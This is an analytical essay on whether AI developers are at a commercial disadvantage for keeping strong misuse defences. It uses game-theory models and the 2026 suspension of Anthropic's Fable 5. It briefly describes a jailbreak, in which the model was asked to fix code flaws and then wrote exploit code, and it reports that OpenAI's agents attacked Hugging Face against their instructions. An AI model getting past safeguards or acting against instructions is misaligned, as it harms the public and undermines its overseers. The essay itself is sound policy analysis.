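Two hypothetical firms sell similar models. Each earns 100 a year and spends 50 on inference. Classifiers would cost each firm 2.5 a year if they added 5% to that spending, or 0.5 if they added 1%. The figures are illustrative, though Anthropic has published overheads of about 5% and 1%.

Suppose one firm drops its classifiers and the other keeps them. The first firm saves the cost of running them and refuses fewer harmless requests, so some of its rival's customers switch to it. If those customers pay 8 and cost 4 to serve, the firm gains 4 in profit and its rival loses 4, ignoring the small amount the rival saves by running classifiers for fewer customers. But the first firm also risks a lawsuit, a ban or a scandal if its model is misused.

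Let k be the computing saved, g the profit on customers who switch, and L the extra loss the firm can expect to suffer itself. Dropping the classifiers pays when

k + g > L.

The condition is the same if the rival has already dropped its classifiers, because the firm can then win back customers it would otherwise lose. If both firms drop them, neither wins customers from the other, so each saves k and risks L. Both end up worse off than if they had kept the classifiers when L is greater than k. The firms therefore face a true prisoner's dilemma only when

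k < L < k + g.

The table shows each firm's profit before other expenses, with k = 2.5 and g = 4.

| Firm's own expected loss (L) | Both keep | Drops alone | Keeps alone | Both drop | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 53 | 43.5 | 49 | Both drop, and both earn more |
| 4 | 47.5 | 50 | 43.5 | 46 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8 | 47.5 | 46 | 43.5 | 42 | Both keep |

When L is 1, the firms have no dilemma, because each earns 1.5 more when both drop their classifiers. They would have no reason to agree to keep them. If the public's expected loss were 60, society would be far worse off, but the firms would still earn more. When L is 4, both firms would welcome an agreement to keep the classifiers, though each would be tempted to break it.

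In this example, losing customers can easily cost a firm more than the computing for its classifiers. A firm loses 0.5 in profit for every 1 of revenue that moves to a competitor, so losing more than 5% of its customers costs it more than classifiers with a 5% overhead. With a 1% overhead, the threshold is 1% of customers. Cutting the overhead from 5% to 1% reduces the private loss needed to deter a firm, from 6.5 to 4.5. Preventing the false refusals that drive customers away would reduce it to 2.5, even with the overhead still at 5%.

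Cheaper classifiers would also give the firms a reason to cooperate. With an overhead of 1%, each firm would earn 49.5 if both kept their classifiers, more than the 49 in the first row that each would earn if both dropped them. Each would still be tempted to defect, because a firm that dropped its classifiers while the other kept them would earn 53.

Heavier checks could make computing the larger cost again. In August 2026 OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, which adds about 20% in computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is probably not the cost of filtering customers' requests, because OpenAI described stronger monitoring across its development process. But in the example, a defence that added 20% to the cost of inference would cost each firm 10, as much as losing a fifth of its customers.

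### How large must the private loss be?

Without any agreement, a firm in the example would keep a 5% classifier only if its expected loss from misuse were more than 6.5 a year. A 13% yearly chance of losing a full year's margin of 50 equals that. Catastrophic misuse is probably much rarer. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the loss would have to be 6,500, or 130 years of margin, and the firm would go bankrupt long before paying it. Because a company can lose only what it has, the worst disasters may deter it less than their harm to the public would justify.

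L also covers only the extra loss from weaker defences. The government order of June 2026 took Fable 5 off the market even though its defences were among the strongest. If governments are about as likely to restrict well-defended models as poorly defended ones, the risk of a ban gives developers little incentive to maintain good defences.

A firm that would never remove its classifiers might still weaken them. In the row where L is 8, for example, a firm might keep its classifiers but narrow its safety margin. If this wins it customers worth 3 in profit and adds only 1 to its own expected loss, its profit rises from 47.5 to 49.5. If its rival does the same, each firm ends up with 46.5. The large private loss stops the firms from removing their defences completely, but they still face a prisoner's dilemma over the width of the margin.

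This version seems more realistic, partly because a modest defence may deter most attackers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi replied to Amodei that people can get around any classifier, but that making misuse hard and annoying mostly works in practice. He did not think this was the best long-term solution. If he is right, a developer could drop the most expensive part of its defences and see no difference for years, until a more determined attacker appeared.

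However, a narrower margin is not always bad, because a margin can be too wide. A firm can instead win customers by building a more precise classifier, as Anthropic says it did with Fable 5.2. Competition can therefore push a developer to improve its defences, provided it has the staff and time.

### When firms have reason to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analyse the same problem for AI safety work in general in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. AI companies face weaker forms of the same pressures. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on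 other people.

Microsoft warned in 2018 that people could use facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation. Askell and colleagues cite this example and point out that even a company that wants to prevent misuse may find that safeguards cost it more than they bring in, if nobody can hold it liable and no rule requires the safeguards.

They then set out when a company should cooperate. If p is the probability that its rival will keep its defences, the company should keep its own when

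p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its profit if both keep them, b if it keeps them alone, c if it drops them alone, and d if both drop them. With the values in the prisoner's dilemma row, the left side is always 2.5 lower than the right, so no amount of trust is enough.

Trust matters more if attackers choose the weakest model available. Suppose a firm that drops its classifiers alone attracts every attacker and can expect to lose 8. If both firms drop them, the attackers split up and each firm can expect to lose 4. When its rival keeps its classifiers, a firm then earns 47.5 by keeping its own and 46 by dropping them. When its rival drops them, it earns 43.5 by keeping its own and 46 by dropping them too. Each firm therefore does best by doing what its rival does. By the formula, a firm should keep its classifiers if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that its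 rival will.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. But once one firm has given up its defences, the other may do the same, even though both would be better off if neither had.

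Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which apply to misuse defences as follows:

- *High trust*: each firm believes its rival will keep its defences.
- *Shared upside*: both firms earn more when both keep them. Cheaper classifiers help here, and Amodei suggests that companies might share advances in efficiency.
- *Low exposure*: a firm that keeps its defences alone loses little. The fewer harmless requests it blocks, the fewer customers will leave.
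- *Low advantage*: a firm that drops its defences alone gains little, for instance because large customers refuse to buy from it.
- *Shared downside*: both firms suffer if both drop their defences, perhaps because a disaster leads governments to restrict the whole industry.

Firms also compete year after year, so each can respond to what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma row, a firm earns at a yearly rate of 50 while it alone lacks classifiers. If its rival drops them too after a month, the rate falls to 46 for the other 11 months. The firm then earns about 46.3 over the year, less than the 47.5 it would have earned if both had kept their classifiers. Over one year, dropping the classifiers pays only if the rival takes more than four and a half months to respond.

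Outsiders cannot see the thresholds at which a company's classifiers block a request, so a company could weaken a classifier slightly with each update and leave its rivals unsure whether anything had changed. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that companies can see what their rivals do. If it is unclear what counts as breaking a promise, a company may not know when to respond, or may retaliate against a rival that has done nothing wrong.

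### Racing to be first

Classifiers add running costs, and developing and testing defences can also delay a launch. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the pressure this creates, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins the race. With probability s, the winner's AI works, and the winner receives 1 while every other team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone receives 0. A rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when e is 1, and the team does not mind who wins when e is 0.

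In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams, the cut makes a disaster more likely. That costs it ε/n on average. The two effects balance when

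s = μ / (e × n),

with s capped at 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety.

This race becomes more dangerous when teams have information about capabilities. With two teams and e and μ still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

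Misuse defences differ from the precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model in several ways, some of which make the problem worse. In their model, a disaster wipes out the winner's whole reward, yet teams still cut their precautions. A developer whose AI model helps a terrorist may keep most of its revenue, particularly if nobody can prove which AI model the terrorist used. It therefore has less reason to be careful than those teams.

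The danger in the model also depends only on the winner's safety. In the real market, an attacker can use any AI model that is capable enough, even if it isn't the best. The least defended of these may then matter more than the leader, and one more careless developer can increase the danger even if it has no chance of winning.

Other differences reduce the pressure. Several AI companies can earn large revenues at once instead of competing for a single prize, so a month's delay usually loses a company some sales but does not ruin it. Askell and colleagues add that coming second can have advantages, because the company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Developers can also strengthen a classifier after launch, whereas the teams in the race choose their precautions only once.

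The warning that information can make the race more dangerous applies to information about capabilities, such as how close each company is to its next breakthrough. Publishing the results of jailbreak tests could instead make cooperation easier, because a company that can see its rival's defences has less reason to fear that the rival has secretly dropped them.

### A limited budget for safety

A developer can leave its defences weak without being reckless. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The developer uses this "safety budget" for the measures that reduce risk most relative to the usefulness lost. The essay is about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but the same reasoning applies to misuse.

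Redwood Research describes two situations in which developers behave this way. A "rushed reasonable developer" takes the risks seriously but believes it cannot slow down, perhaps because it thinks a less careful competitor is a year behind. With "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks, but employees who care more can win concessions, for example by threatening to quit, as long as the concessions together don't burden the developer too much.

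In both cases, safety can improve through a larger budget or through better techniques. Suppose a firm in the two-firm example is willing to give up 3 in profit. Classifiers with a 5% overhead cost 2.5, which leaves 0.5 to cover losing 1% of its customers to false refusals. If the overhead falls to 1%, the firm has 2.5 left and can afford to lose 5% of its customers. The savings on computing would then pay for a wider safety margin. A firm with no fixed budget might keep the savings as profit instead.

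Redwood Research also argues that a more capable developer will spend more on safety, because it gains less from additional speed. This would help explain why two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the strongest defences in FAR.AI's test. But Google's model did much worse, even though Google is also a large and capable developer. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker than it first appears, because advances spread quickly between companies.

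The budget model works badly when a developer is trying to satisfy someone with different priorities, such as a regulator or the public. The developer will then choose the cheapest measure that satisfies that party, which may do little for safety. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 to get Fable 5 back on the market may be an example. By the company's account, the technique that the classifier blocked added little to what attackers could get elsewhere. Public pressure can therefore increase a company's safety budget without directing the money to the most useful defences.

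### What OpenAI's policy says about rivals

OpenAI has set out in advance what it may do if a competitor is less careful. When it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to meet four conditions first. It would:

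- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a high bar for "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

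The case for the clause is that strict safeguards protect the public less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the condition about overall risk is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers had already moved to the rival's model, and it would have a commercial reason to conclude that most of them had. If several developers each made a change that seemed harmless on its own, the combined effect could be large.

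The last condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could lower them towards the rival's level but not below it. Two companies with this policy could not push each other into removing their safeguards entirely, because neither could be the first to fall below the other. Both could still lower their safeguards towards those of a third company that had made no such promise.

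The clause might even discourage a rival from weakening its defences. In the prisoner's dilemma row, a firm that expects its competitor to follow soon has little to gain by going first. But OpenAI did not present the clause as a threat, and weakening its own defences in response would expose the public to more danger. The clause is also a weak deterrent because OpenAI says only that it may adjust its requirements, and it must meet several conditions first.

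Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published the update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", citing how it handles the level of assurance required of safeguards. The critique also expresses moderate concern about OpenAI's risk thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, and notes that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to the highest, "Critical", level of capability.

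OpenAI reached that level in cybersecurity with Astra in 2026. That August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version. Its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement on 1 September, so the clause about rivals was apparently still in place then.

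Askell and colleagues quote a 2018 statement in which OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI first. OpenAI could hold to both this pledge and the 2025 clause, because the clause concerns a careless rival. Only the 2025 clause addresses the situation Amodei fears.

Companies also have good reasons to change their safety rules. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly found, through its own voluntary rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it is easy to draw lines that seem important at first and look silly later. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it learned something or because a rival was gaining on it. Anthropic may have retreated from its 30-day data retention rule for either reason or both.

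OpenAI now describes the commercial problem much as Amodei does. On 30 November 2026 it called for shared safety standards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), it wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new level of capability, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially. It also said that pausing the training and testing of its most powerful models in September had hurt its competitive position. The proposal is mainly about keeping control of future AI systems. OpenAI, like Anthropic, would also benefit if its rivals had to accept the same costs.

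## Have developers with strong defences lost ground in the market?

If strong defences put a developer at a disadvantage, some of its customers should be leaving over refusals. Its models might also score worse with their defences on, or reach the market later than similar models from rivals. Without a disadvantage, a well-defended developer would keep its share of sales against a poorly defended rival with an equally good model at the same price. Real developers cannot be compared this cleanly, because they change their models and prices at the same time as their safeguards. The closest case is Anthropic, which ran unusually strict defences from June 2026 while its sales were growing fast.

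### Revenue

Anthropic reports its sales as a run rate, the revenue it would earn in a year if business continued at its current level. The company calculates this by scaling up customers' usage charges from the latest 28 days and one month of subscriptions to a full year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Nobody outside the company has verified the internal data, and Anthropic warns that actual revenue may differ materially.

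The first two figures in the table come from a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. The July figure is less certain because Reuters got it from one unnamed source.

| Date | Run rate | Anthropic's most capable model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | On general sale, with narrow weapons classifiers |
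| April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Mythos Preview, for selected partners only |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Mythos Preview, for selected partners only |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Fable 5 on general sale, with very wide safety margins and the 30-day data rule |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Fable 5.1 on general sale, with fewer blocks |

Anthropic's sales grew when it introduced its strictest defences. Its run rate rose by about 38% between May and the end of July, and by about 25% in the next three months, while it was relaxing those defences. If refusals had been the main thing holding sales back, one would expect growth to have sped up in that second period. But other factors could have slowed it. Fast growth is harder to sustain as a company gets larger. Anthropic also cut its Opus prices in September, so it earned less from the same amount of use, and OpenAI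 released GPT-6 Astra that month.

The slowdown is clearer in the quarterly figures. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Revenue grew 45% from the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Growth must have been faster the quarter before, with revenue more than doubling from the first quarter to the second, because the total for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

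The commentator thezvi blames Anthropic's slowdown on data retention, unpopular Opus models and OpenAI's Astra model, and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, less than four weeks before the quarter ended. Investors responded to the slowdown by cutting their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, presumably for Anthropic's run rate. Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of October.

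Growth this fast would hide a moderate loss of customers. Suppose that refusals and the data retention rule had cost Anthropic 5% of its sales by the end of July. Without them, its run rate would have been about $68 billion instead of $65 billion. Over the next three months, its run rate grew by that difference about every three weeks. A 5% loss would matter a great deal to a mature business, but in these figures it would look like a short delay in growth.

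Profit is a little more informative than revenue about the computing cost of defences. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic had $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That implies about $9.9 billion of computing costs and $1.8 billion of profit. If misuse classifiers took up 5% of the computing, the share Amodei gave for some models, they cost about $500 million, or 3% of revenue. If they took up 1%, they cost about $100 million. Both figures are upper limits, because some of the computing may have been used to train models, which doesn't require these classifiers. At the higher figure, a rival without classifiers could have charged 3% less and earned the same profit per sale.

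Anthropic has also gained on its largest competitor. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic. By October 2026, PYMNTS put OpenAI's annual run rate near $50 billion, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year. But Axios had reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI two weeks earlier, so it is unclear which company was ahead.

This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of defences, because OpenAI's are strong too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. A comparison with Google and xAI would be more useful, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in their models. But Google earns most of its money from other products, and customers may choose its AI models because they already use the services that include them.

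Total revenue can also mislead because a few large buyers account for so much of it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If either left over price or a business dispute, the drop in revenue could be larger than any likely effect of refusals. One client's expansion could also hide the loss of many small security firms.

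The number of large customers is less sensitive to what any one of them does. Anthropic had 500 business customers spending over $1 million a year in February and more than 1,000 in April. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months. The September measure is stricter for new customers, who may not have been buying for a full year. Anthropic therefore kept gaining large customers while complaints about Fable 5 were loudest, although these counts do not measure how many existing customers bought less.

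### Rankings

Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September, higher than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 56. Earlier in the month, Fable 5.1 and Astra had shared first place with 53.

Opus 5.5 was tested with fallback included, so its score already reflects some of the effect of its defences. A developer can evidently use safeguards that interrupt some requests and still have the highest-ranked product. Artificial Analysis would have to test the same model without the safeguards to measure how much they lowered the score. Opus 5.5 might have led by more without them, or the difference might have been too small to notice.

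The penalty also depends heavily on the test. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's score barely fell on a broad index but fell sharply on graduate-level science, so a buyer who relies on an overall ranking would hardly notice the effect of the defences.

Leads also change quickly. After Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, one commentator, thezvi, judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release. He attributed the lead to the model's quality and did not suggest that customers had changed their minds about safeguards.

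The Opus models also make it harder to see how many sales Fable loses because of its defences. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic chose not to apply its data retention rule to the latest Opus model. A bank that rejected Fable over that rule could buy Opus instead, and Anthropic would keep the customer, whereas a smaller developer with only one leading model would lose the sale.

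### The suspension of Fable 5

The most serious commercial setback linked to a misuse defence came from a government. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after US officials helped test its safeguards. According to *Investor and Informant*, in the newsletter aicentral, Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that day or the next. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views, though Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* says it is unclear whether Amazon had started the tests on its own. Amazon had conflicting interests, because it is a major investor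 in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing but also sells competing models.

The technique needed little skill. Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them.

Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Amodei argued that the problem was narrow, and the company refused. At about 5:20 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and shut both models down by 10 p.m.

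The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic's position said nobody had told the company about a national security threat before it received the deadline.

The order barred only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it, wherever that person is (Fortune, 2026). Some of Anthropic's own employees lost access. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it had to withdraw the models from Americans too.

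Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique but also causes more false refusals in ordinary programming. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let the company restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, and customers who used it through other companies' clouds waited a little longer.

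### Was the government's concern reasonable?

Officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They had some reason to be careful, since Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A working bypass might have been the start of something broader, and officials had only about a day to find out. The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, according to a Semafor report that Financial Express summarises. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic disputed the claim and said officials had never raised the subject.

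Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models had found the same flaws when it tested them, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. The company warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers in Amazon's report had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had asked her to review the report. In an open letter covered by Fortune (2026), security experts argued that AI had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They added that Fable's protections were so aggressive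 that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

The disagreement is about whether to judge a jailbreak by what it has produced so far or by what it might lead to. Anthropic has strong evidence about what this one has produced, because anyone with access to the other models could repeat its tests. Its evidence about what the jailbreak might lead to is weaker, because a user might have been able to push the technique further on Fable even though Haiku produced the same exploit code. The best evidence that users could not do so is that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

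Anthropic also says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government suspended a product whose defences its own specialists rated highly.

The order may also have had causes unrelated to the jailbreak. Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict over military uses of Claude, and one unnamed source told Axios that hiring Moussouris had made matters worse. An administration official said they did not see other models as national security threats. Officials may have held that view simply because Mythos was more capable than its rivals, but it still makes the order a poor guide to how the government would treat another company with the same flaw.

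### What the suspension cost

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost, but a rough estimate is possible because its other models stayed on sale. At a run rate of $50 billion, the company would take in about $2.5 billion in 18 days. If Fable 5 would have accounted for a tenth of that, and half of the affected customers used Opus instead, Anthropic lost about $120 million, or 1% of its second-quarter revenue. The tenth and the half are both guesses. The true loss may have been smaller, since many subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June.

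As part of the return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to work beside the government's testers. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These commitments continue long after the suspension and take staff and chips that could otherwise serve customers.

Damage to trust is harder to estimate. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift towards AI models made in their own countries. According to aicentral, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its open-weight GLM-5.2 within a day of the order and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Its shares closed up 33% the following Monday, but investors were also reacting to the new model, and a higher share price does not mean that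 Anthropic's customers had switched.

The suspension did not deter Anthropic's investors. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus named the suspension as an example of government action that could happen again and seriously damage its reputation. Its share sale in November was still the largest in history, as Metz reports, and after a first-day jump the shares were trading slightly above the $83 offer price a few days later. Investors may have cared much more about growth than about the risk of another suspension.

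The episode gives developers a reason to spend money on finding gaps early and fixing them fast, because doubts about one defence took a product off the market for nearly three weeks, only three days after launch. But some of the strongest defences on the market did not prevent the suspension, so a developer could reasonably conclude that better relations with the government would protect its sales more than extra spending on classifiers. Even so, Anthropic would probably have been worse off with weak defences. It had held back Mythos-class models from general sale until it had safeguards it trusted, and a universal jailbreak would have been much harder to play down.

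### Other launches delayed or narrowed

Before Fable 5, Anthropic had delayed the general release of a Mythos-class model by about two months. Forrester says the company gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in April and expanded the group to 150 in June. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by more than half between the April and May reports, so demand for its older models was strong enough for it to wait. Forrester doubted that a company about to sell shares would have held back its best model for long.

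OpenAI has faced similar restrictions, even if only Anthropic had to withdraw a model that was already on sale. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. Axios reports that rumours had pointed to a release earlier in the summer, and that OpenAI paused some work on its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Only this restriction, meant to keep customers from using Astra for cyberattacks, was a defence against misuse. The pause followed an incident in which AI agents acted against their instructions. The earlier release date was only a rumour, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay was.

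Any delay mattered commercially because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released Astra. By then the two companies' positions had partly reversed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's promise of fewer interventions with OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. If OpenAI's customers now face similar interruptions, Anthropic is at less of a disadvantage to its main rival, though both could still lose business to developers that block less.

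ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model, and that Mark Zuckerberg had cited safety and security concerns as the reason. That description covers more than misuse, and a company can cite such concerns when a delay has other causes.

In these cases, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted or delayed their best models and remained the two leading sellers. A delay harms a developer less when its only rivals with comparable models also have to delay.

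### What buyers ask for

Developers' product changes suggest what customers complain about. According to Axios, Anthropic designed the September update to answer criticism of Fable 5's price, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Metz reports that more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms, helped the company develop its new system for storing records. Anthropic probably thought the complaints were affecting sales, or it would not have done this much work.

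The update reduced refusals on a known date, but Anthropic released a more capable model, cut costs and announced a change to its data rules at the same time. If sales rose afterwards, nobody could tell how much of the increase came from fewer refusals.

Some buyers may also prefer a well-defended model. Forrester advises companies to make suppliers disclose which AI models and guardrails they use, and to write safety obligations into contracts with suppliers that use Fable 5. If many companies followed this advice, a developer with weak defences could lose contracts. But Forrester also says customers still need their own safeguards for anything they want to detect or prevent. Buyers who already have to pay for their own safeguards have less reason to pay extra for the developer's safeguards.

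The clearest case of a developer losing sales over limits on use involved the US government, though the limits were not misuse defences in the usual sense. Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) reports that the company's revenue run rate passed $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks before. Private demand evidently grew by more than the company lost in government sales. A developer that depended on government work could not have absorbed the loss so easily.

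### Do weak defences cost sales?

Strong defences would be less of a disadvantage if customers and governments punished weak ones, but so far there is little sign of this. FAR.AI published its results in July, and xAI later released new versions of Grok. Despite those results, neither xAI nor Google appears to have received anything like the order that took Fable 5 off the market.

xAI's later improvement on F5's security ranking could be a response to pressure from customers, but it could equally be the result of work that was already under way. Weak defences may also go unpunished because the models that have them are less capable of serious harm, or because nobody has traced a major attack back to them.

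A disaster could change this quickly. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Developers that had spent money on strong defences would then suffer some of the consequences of a rival's weak ones.

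## Can common rules remove the disadvantage?

A common rule evens out the cost of misuse defences only if it binds every serious competitor to a measurable level of robustness. In the two-firm example, when dropping its defences would cost a firm only 1 a year in expected losses, each firm earns 47.5 if a rule makes both keep their classifiers. If the rule binds only one firm, that firm earns 43.5 and its rival can earn 53. A rule that leaves out an important competitor can therefore lock in the disadvantage it was meant to remove.

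Inspectors need to measure robustness because a firm could keep a classifier that blocks almost nothing. In the same example, a firm that drops its classifiers while its rival keeps them gains 5.5. If inspectors caught half of such cases, the fine would have to exceed 11, or 11% of the firm's revenue, to deter it. If they couldn't measure robustness, they might catch nobody, and then no fine would deter it.

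### What the laws require

Most of the laws passed so far require disclosure but let developers decide how strong their defences should be. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, finds four duties in all of them. A developer must write a safety protocol, publish at least a redacted version, assess its models' dangerous abilities, and take steps to reduce the risk. The American state bills all cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so misuse defences fall within these duties.

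A developer with weak classifiers can describe them accurately in its published protocol and still comply with the law. If the law also holds developers to what they publish, they have a reason to promise less.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply | The Act itself does not require outside evaluation |
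| California SB 53 | In force | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved | Required, with audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2 June | Issued | The government may test models early if the company agrees |
| White House accord of September | Signed, but not legally enforceable | Signatories promise an external auditor |

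CSIS finds that the EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, and that officials can add smaller models they consider dangerous. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter calls for defences that are robust to jailbreaking, but it does not set the share of attacks they must stop or the hours of attack they must withstand. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether defences as different as those of Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both qualify.

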